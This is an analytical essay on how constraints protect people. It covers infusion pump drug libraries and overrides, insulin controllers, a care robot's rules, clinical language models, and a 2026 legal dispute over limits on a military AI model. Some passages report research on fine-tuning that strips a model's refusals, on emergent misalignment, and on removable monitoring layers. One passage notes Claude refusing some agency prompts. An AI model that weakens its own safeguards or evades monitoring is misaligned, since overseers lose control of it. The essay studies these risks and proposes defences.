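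A second tool turned the model into computer code, and the team wrote more code to connect it to the motor, sensors and buttons of a used pump. They tested this combination but did not prove it correct. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* says engineers can prove that software derived from a verified model conforms to it. Such a proof would be a stronger result than testing.

Other researchers have looked for mistakes in the requirements and assumptions. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) checked whether any program could meet the requirements for each of the controller's six components, whatever inputs it received. The requirements for five components passed, but those for the component that manages the infusion contained a subtle error. This kind of check can find requirements that no program could meet, but it can't detect achievable requirements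 that are medically wrong.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) examines a pump that must not deliver medicine after a power failure. In the paper's model, the pump is guaranteed to follow this rule if the nurse plugs it in, completes the treatment and only then unplugs it. If anyone unplugs it during treatment, such as a cleaner who needs the socket, the guarantee no longer holds.

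*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies verification to the controls of the T34 syringe driver, because small screens and limited input buttons contribute to design errors. Verified controls could make a nurse less likely to enter the wrong number by accident, but they cannot check whether the prescribed number was right.

### Limits that nurses can override

Many hospital pumps contain a drug library, a list of drugs with permitted doses. If a nurse enters a dose above a hard limit, the pump refuses it. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can dismiss. Some pumps also warn about large changes in the infusion rate.

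Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions:

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Share that staff overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None, because the pump does not allow it |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% |

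Nurses may have had good reason to override the warnings, since doctors often want to raise a dose step by step. The data did not record whether each override was appropriate. But an alarm that staff dismiss more than nine times in ten offers weak protection against the occasional dangerous dose. Still, about 81,000 of the soft-limit warnings led staff to change the infusion.

Souza and colleagues call it a "good catch" when an alert leads someone to reprogram the pump, and hard limits produced 68% of these catches. However, they count every hard-limit alert as a catch, even though a nurse can instead respond by leaving the drug library and programming the pump in basic mode. Staff ran 3.9% of all infusions, or about 540,000, in basic mode. A hard limit is therefore a built-in constraint only on infusions that use the library. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, the pump's manufacturer,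 and their data end in 2020.

Hospitals can make bypassing less common. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where staff in six intensive care units always used the library once pharmacists and nurses could see any bypass as it happened. Other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Some limits had been too strict, so the hospital changed them.

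The evidence that hard limits catch real mistakes is stronger in newborn care. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum from 2014 to 2016, some by as much as 29 times. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were true discrepancies, while the other five may have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly. In the same period, staff overrode 8,075 of the 10,168 warnings at soft maximums, or 79%.

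### A correct limit and a wrong weight

Suppose a hospital sets a hard limit of 0.1 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight per hour. A patient weighs 70 kilograms (154 pounds), but someone reads "154" on a form and enters it as kilograms.

| | Weight | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patient | 70 kg | 7.0 mg per hour |
| Patient in the pump's record | 154 kg | 15.4 mg per hour |

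If the prescribing software uses the same weight, it may recommend 15.4 milligrams per hour, and the pump will deliver it without an alert. The patient receives 2.2 times the maximum, even though a proof that the pump never exceeds 0.1 milligrams per recorded kilogram is still valid.

Hospitals do confuse pounds with kilograms. AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a case in which a nurse recorded a 25-pound child's weight as 25 kilograms. Nobody noticed during the emergency visit, and the child received four doses that were too large, though the only significant effect was mild diarrhoea. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes another patient who received an overdose after the same mistake.

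Software could compare a child's weight with their age, since 25 kilograms is typical of an eight-year-old but would look wrong for a toddler. This check is less useful for adults, because some weigh 154 kilograms. An absolute maximum of 12 milligrams per hour would catch the error in the example, but it would also block a correct rate of 13 for a patient who weighs 130 kilograms.

The opposite error shows why a stricter limit is not always safer. If someone mistakes a weight of 70 kilograms for 70 pounds and converts it to kilograms, the recorded weight is about 32 kilograms and the pump blocks any rate above 3.2 milligrams per hour. The patient may remain in pain, and the nurse has good reason to switch to basic mode.

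A scale that sends kilograms straight to the record would remove the conversion, as long as staff use it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found that the most frequent breakdown was staff not obtaining an accurate weight. Some estimated it, and others assumed an old entry was still right. The Advisory recommends weighing every patient at triage or admission. This would do more for the patient in the example than another proof about the pump.

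### Insulin and differences between patients

A hospital can correct a recorded weight by weighing the patient, but some facts about a patient change during treatment and cannot be measured directly. This is a central problem for automated insulin delivery, which people with type 1 diabetes use to control their blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin is needed, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in glucose, but withholding it for too long is also dangerous, so stopping the pump does not keep the patient safe indefinitely.

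Consider a controller that must keep glucose above 70 milligrams per decilitre. The patient is at 180, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 to 60, depending on the person. A verifier has to assume the largest effect:

highest safe dose = (180 − 70) / 60 ≈ 1.8 units

For a patient at the cautious end of the range, 1.8 units lowers glucose only to 126, which may be higher than the doctor wants. Engineers could fit a narrower range to each patient. But if exercise then makes the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers glucose by 80, the same dose lowers it to 36, and the patient may lose consciousness even though the controller followed its rule.

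The calculation also has to allow for sensor error and earlier doses. If the sensor may read 20 too high, the limit falls to 1.5 units. If one unit from an earlier dose has yet to take effect, the limit falls further, to half a unit. A pump that checked each dose separately could approve several doses that were safe individually but together caused an overdose.

Researchers have verified controllers against more detailed models of the body. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, studied a simple controller that switches between preset insulin rates. They calculated bounds on all the glucose levels the model could reach during a 12-hour night, and used them to verify that glucose stayed in a safe range. The result would not cover a patient who developed an illness the model leaves out.

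In *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (2015), Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues argue for checking the device both before and during use. They demonstrate a tool that tests controllers in simulation, searching for meals, sensor errors and other conditions that cause the controllers to fail to meet their requirements.

Some commercial insulin pumps already act as runtime enforcers by suspending delivery when they predict that glucose will fall too low. Insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, so the pumps have to act early, just as a shield has to apply a vehicle's brakes early.

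Regulators also accept evidence from simulators. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Its 300 virtual patients represented differences between people. If a controller kept all 300 safe, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that it fails fewer than one patient in 100, provided the virtual patients were a fair sample of real ones. Conformal guarantees depend on a similar assumption.

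### A care robot with exceptions in its rules

An insulin controller keeps blood glucose within a range, but a carer also has to decide when to encourage a patient, when to respect a refusal and when to call for help. De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time to enforce such duties. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre.

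Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot must instead give them an approved snack and inform the nurse. When the conditions change, the enforcer works out which duty applies and sends it to the robot, which puts that duty ahead of its planned tasks. The enforcer can therefore order actions, unlike the guard in the GRACE therapy assistant, which can only block them.

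The enforcer selected the expected duties in all 750 test cases, with a mean delay of 76 milliseconds. The tests used random combinations of conditions, so by the 3/*n* rule they support an error rate below one in 250 for such combinations. However, to keep the sensors from affecting the results, De Sanctis and colleagues had the test program supply the conditions directly and simulate the robot's responses. They also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet handle time limits.

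The tests are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that the robot can recognise when those rules apply. If a smartwatch misses a fall in glucose, the robot will explain to a patient who urgently needs food why they cannot eat.

The rules themselves can also produce a poor decision. During training, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule then lists three exceptions:

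- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
- If the exercise has caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse.

The program checks these exceptions in order and stops at the first false one. If a patient completes every repetition but strains a shoulder, the first exception is false, so the program ignores the injury and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software.

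In a test of this case, the next exercise would count as the correct response, because the expected answers follow the same logic as the rules. Four academics in computing-related fields reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, but a physiotherapist might have objected to the order.

### Clinical language models

Language models give medical advice on far more subjects than nine rules could cover. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had consulted specialists. The recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but the type of error matters when choosing between added constraints and built-in guarantees. About 77% of the errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test the patient needed, and a filter that blocks dangerous advice cannot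 correct these.

Even a simple added constraint can disappear as developers release new versions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) checked whether answers from several generations of models included medical disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

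Users therefore cannot assume that a trained behavior will persist in the next release. The advice may not have become more harmful, since the newer models may also have been more accurate. A company could guarantee the disclaimer by having ordinary software print it beside every medical answer, but patients might soon ignore it, as nurses often ignore soft limits.

A stronger built-in constraint limits what the model can do. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes some riskier drug groups, including those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class.

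Ordinary code can check that a drug is on the approved list and that the patient already has a prescription for it. If every renewal passes through that code, no conversation with the model can produce a prescription for an excluded drug. But the code cannot establish that an approved drug is still suitable for the patient. The patient may have become pregnant or developed kidney disease since the last prescription, and that information has to come from the patient or the medical record.

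### What the FDA requires

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from US medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

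FDA guidance from January 2026 gives developers more freedom, for example when software offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. Infusion pumps and insulin controllers remain devices, and software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation.

The fourth condition makes the professional the main safeguard. That is reasonable only if their review catches mistakes, and the Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors gives reason to doubt that it does. The law requires that a doctor be able to check the reasoning, but a busy doctor may not check it.

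A manufacturer that expects to change a device after approval can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future modifications, how the company will test each one and how it will assess the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits developers who retrain their models often, because the regulator agrees the tests in advance. A manufacturer that relies on a proof could commit in its plan to a new proof for each version, but the plan would also need to include a check that the world model still fits the patients.

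### Measuring harm to patients

Hospitals could find out how much a guarantee about a device protects patients by sorting their serious incidents into three groups. In the first, the device violated its specification, as the Therac-25 did. In the second, it met the specification but received wrong data, such as a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. In the third, the data were correct but the device's rule was wrong for the patient. Formal verification would help most if the first group were large. If most incidents fell into the second, better scales, sensors and records would help more.

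The investigators would have to look beyond the device's log. In the example with the wrong weight, the log would show a dose within the limit and no alert. Blood tests and independent measurements of the patient's weight would reveal the overdose.

A trial could then compare wards that add a protection, such as scales linked to the pumps, with wards that do not. Suppose one infusion in a thousand delivers an overdose and the linked scales halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 infusions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The typical institution in Souza and colleagues' data ran 223 infusions a day, so it would take about seven months to run 47,000. The trial would need more infusions if errors clustered in particular wards.

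Insulin controllers allow a more direct test of the world model. Each evening, the verifier could record the predicted range for a patient's overnight glucose, and researchers could compare it with an independent measurement. If the guarantee is meant to cover every case, a single night outside the range while the sensor and pump were working properly would show that the model is wrong. If it allows one failure in a thousand nights, researchers would need about 3,000 independent nights without a failure to support it. They would also have to report results separately for children, pregnant patients and people with other illnesses, because the model could fail for one group even if the average result was good.

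## Who can remove the constraint

A hospital can raise or delete a hard limit in its pumps' drug library, and a proof that the pumps follow the library will still be valid. Guarantees about a mechanism that enforces limits assume that nobody alters the mechanism, which is hardest to ensure when the person who wants the change owns the machine.

A hospital may accidentally weaken a model's constraints while adapting it to its own work. A user may also bypass a constraint against the hospital's wishes, as a nurse does by switching a pump to basic mode. In both cases the system's owner wants the constraint and has reason to protect it, for example with passwords and access logs. But if the owner decides to remove it, the patients, clients or civilians it protects need somebody else to defend it.

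### Losing a safeguard by accident

A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old briefs may change the weights that make the model refuse improper requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data contained nothing harmful. One likely reason is that the model always does what the user asks in such data, so it learns to comply more often.

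Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training a medical model on bad examples in one speciality might therefore affect its behaviour in others. Deliberate retraining is a more direct threat, as the Stanford laboratory's attacks on Claude Haiku and GPT-4o showed.

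Ordinary quality checks can miss the loss of refusals after fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to write better discharge letters, and the share of dangerous requests it refuses falls from 99% to 90%. The model now answers ten times as many of them, but the hospital may notice only that the letters have improved. The hospital therefore has to repeat its safety tests after every change to the model. It can also add examples of proper refusals to the training data, and check exact rules, such as maximum doses, with a separate program that fine-tuning does not affect.

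### Models that anyone can modify

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can retrain those models or run them without the filters the developers use on their own servers.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Some train a model so that its refusals are harder to undo, but attackers have often succeeded by changing how they retrain it. Others leave dangerous material out of the original training data, as Maini and colleagues did in part. This can hold up better because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, but a determined attacker may be able to do so. Neither method is guaranteed to stop someone with enough data and computing power.

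Leaving knowledge out of a model is also poorly suited to the duties of soldiers and doctors. A model that warns against lethal doses has to contain information about which doses are lethal, and one that helps soldiers avoid attacking hospitals has to recognise hospitals.

### Built-in rules are exposed too

Explicit ethical rules have the same weakness. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) found that a small change could make a robot's ethical module produce harmful behavior. To protect a person, such a module has to predict which actions would hurt them, and an attacker could use the same predictions to cause harm. Winfield's earlier proof about a related program covers only the version the researchers checked, not an altered copy.

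Making a system's rules easy to correct often makes them easy to corrupt as well. If somebody ranked truthfulness above life in Drechsler and Plump's system, the program would tell an attacker where to find the intended victim. Only someone who reviewed its record of violations would notice.

Built-in rules make tampering easier to detect. An inspector can compare the installed program and its settings with the approved version, and any difference needs an explanation. The same comparison would show that a model's weights had changed, but a hospital can have good reasons to adapt its model, and nobody can tell from the new weights alone whether the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse.

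### The Pentagon's demand

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, openly clashed with Anthropic over who should set the limits on a military model. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. That autumn, it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude.

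According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

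On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and allowing the Pentagon to exclude its products. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

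Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws.

### Which safeguards the Pentagon could have ignored

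The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The California court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version, which were weaker or absent in Claude Gov:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow Anthropic's principles and refuse some tasks | Also shapes the model, which Anthropic tailored to government work |
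| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract with a longer list of forbidden uses | A contract with fewer restrictions, but always including the two in dispute |

The two disputed restrictions were therefore promises in a contract. If a military unit had connected Claude to a weapon, Anthropic could not have detected or stopped it. The company could not access, alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and could change Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement. Hosting the model this way protected the Pentagon from interference by Anthropic but did not enforce the company's limits.

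Training might still have made Claude refuse a task, though nobody could guarantee that it would. In the main example from the litigation, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem.

### Two courts and two definitions

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law was baseless. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth's formal determination, one of his officials had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here."

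The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that Anthropic falls under the law because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives are good. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

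The majority also disagreed with the California court about the government's motive. It points out, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for safety limits for years without penalty and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the contract term. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant to stop deceptive or subversive interference, not a company that openly enforces known restrictions.

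Under the majority's reading, a safeguard can become a legal liability because it works against the customer's wishes. A supplier whose model reliably refused to select human targets would meet the definition more clearly than one whose limits were only stated in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the second law, but the California court's injunction blocks the designation under the first.

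### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed terms for using its models on classified military networks. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues report in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* that the agreement bars domestic mass surveillance and requires human oversight of any use of force. OpenAI appeared to have obtained the limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

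The reported wording is weaker than that description. It forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may leave many autonomous weapons unrestricted. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy to require human control in fewer cases, which would narrow OpenAI's ban but would not have changed Anthropic's.

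OpenAI also claims to keep control of its safety measures. If it decides which filters run and the military cannot bypass them, it has a technical means of enforcing its limits, which Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. But a filter would still have to recognise a forbidden use. A request to compare two photographs of a truck may look the same whether an analyst is counting vehicles or a weapon is about to fire.

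Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a press report that the California court describes. He leads a competitor and offered no test results. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim because many of the contract documents Biddle obtained are heavily redacted.

### A private veto or an unchecked state

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's directors. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

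Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also objects on practical grounds that a vendor's continued control over lawful uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty. A Pentagon official said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military telephone them in real time to request an exception. A commander under missile attack may not have time to call. Mistaken refusals are also a risk, because military requests look more dangerous than most.

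At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can prove that such a model will obey a lawful order or identify a lawful target. Amodei based his objection to autonomous weapons on the second problem.

The phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only if somebody independent decides what is lawful. Dorsey and colleagues point out that the Pentagon reviews the legality of its own conduct, and argue that legal limits become flexible when the executive judges itself. A state that wanted to watch a whole city once needed thousands of officers, some of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. A model that performs any task its operators call lawful removes much of that check. Civilians in other countries are worse off because they cannot vote for the government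 that might attack them.

A company can abandon its own limits under commercial pressure, and Dorsey and colleagues note that Anthropic had just softened some of its safety commitments. They regard such limits as a useful extra precaution that cannot replace a state's duty to review its weapons. They also criticise Anthropic for objecting to autonomous weapons mainly because they are unreliable, which implies that they would be acceptable once the technology improved.

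The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against one that announces its limits before the government signs a contract, because the government can then buy from someone else. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. However, if every leading developer imposed the same limits, the government would have no other supplier, and a few companies would in effect be making military policy. That would be a good reason for Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to a negotiation between a company and the Pentagon.

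### Making a constraint hold against its owner

A constraint that nobody can remove is dangerous if it is wrong. The hospital whose pump limits were too strict, for example, needed to change them. It is better to make removal slow, visible and dependent on more than one organisation.

Arkin's two-key rule for changing a military robot's prohibitions helps only if the keyholders decide independently. If both follow the same general's orders, the second key adds no protection. An outside inspector would have to hold one of the keys to prevent the army itself from changing the prohibitions.

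Even a perfect lock on one system doesn't stop the owner from buying another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. A limit therefore has to bind every supplier, or the owner itself, through a rule that someone else can enforce:

| Owner | How it could remove a constraint | Who could stop or punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Delete a limit from the drug library | Health inspectors, or a court after an injury |
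| Law firm | Switch off its citation check | The court that receives the filing |
| Armed force | Change the weapon's software or buy another model | The legislature, domestic courts, or other states under a treaty |

The last row is the weakest. The D.C. Circuit left it to the president and the Secretary of War to weigh the risks, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to find out what has changed. Legislators could require the military to report every constraint it removes to a committee with access to classified information. Dorsey and colleagues call for binding international rules, which would also give other states grounds to object.

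A treaty could start with limits that inspectors can check, such as how long a weapon may search for targets and how far it may travel. If a country secretly removed the limits from 100 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered drone. They would need the approved software for comparison and enough access to confirm that the drones were running it. The country could still replace the software after they left, so inspectors would have to return without warning. The control hardware would also need seals that show whether anyone had opened it between visits.
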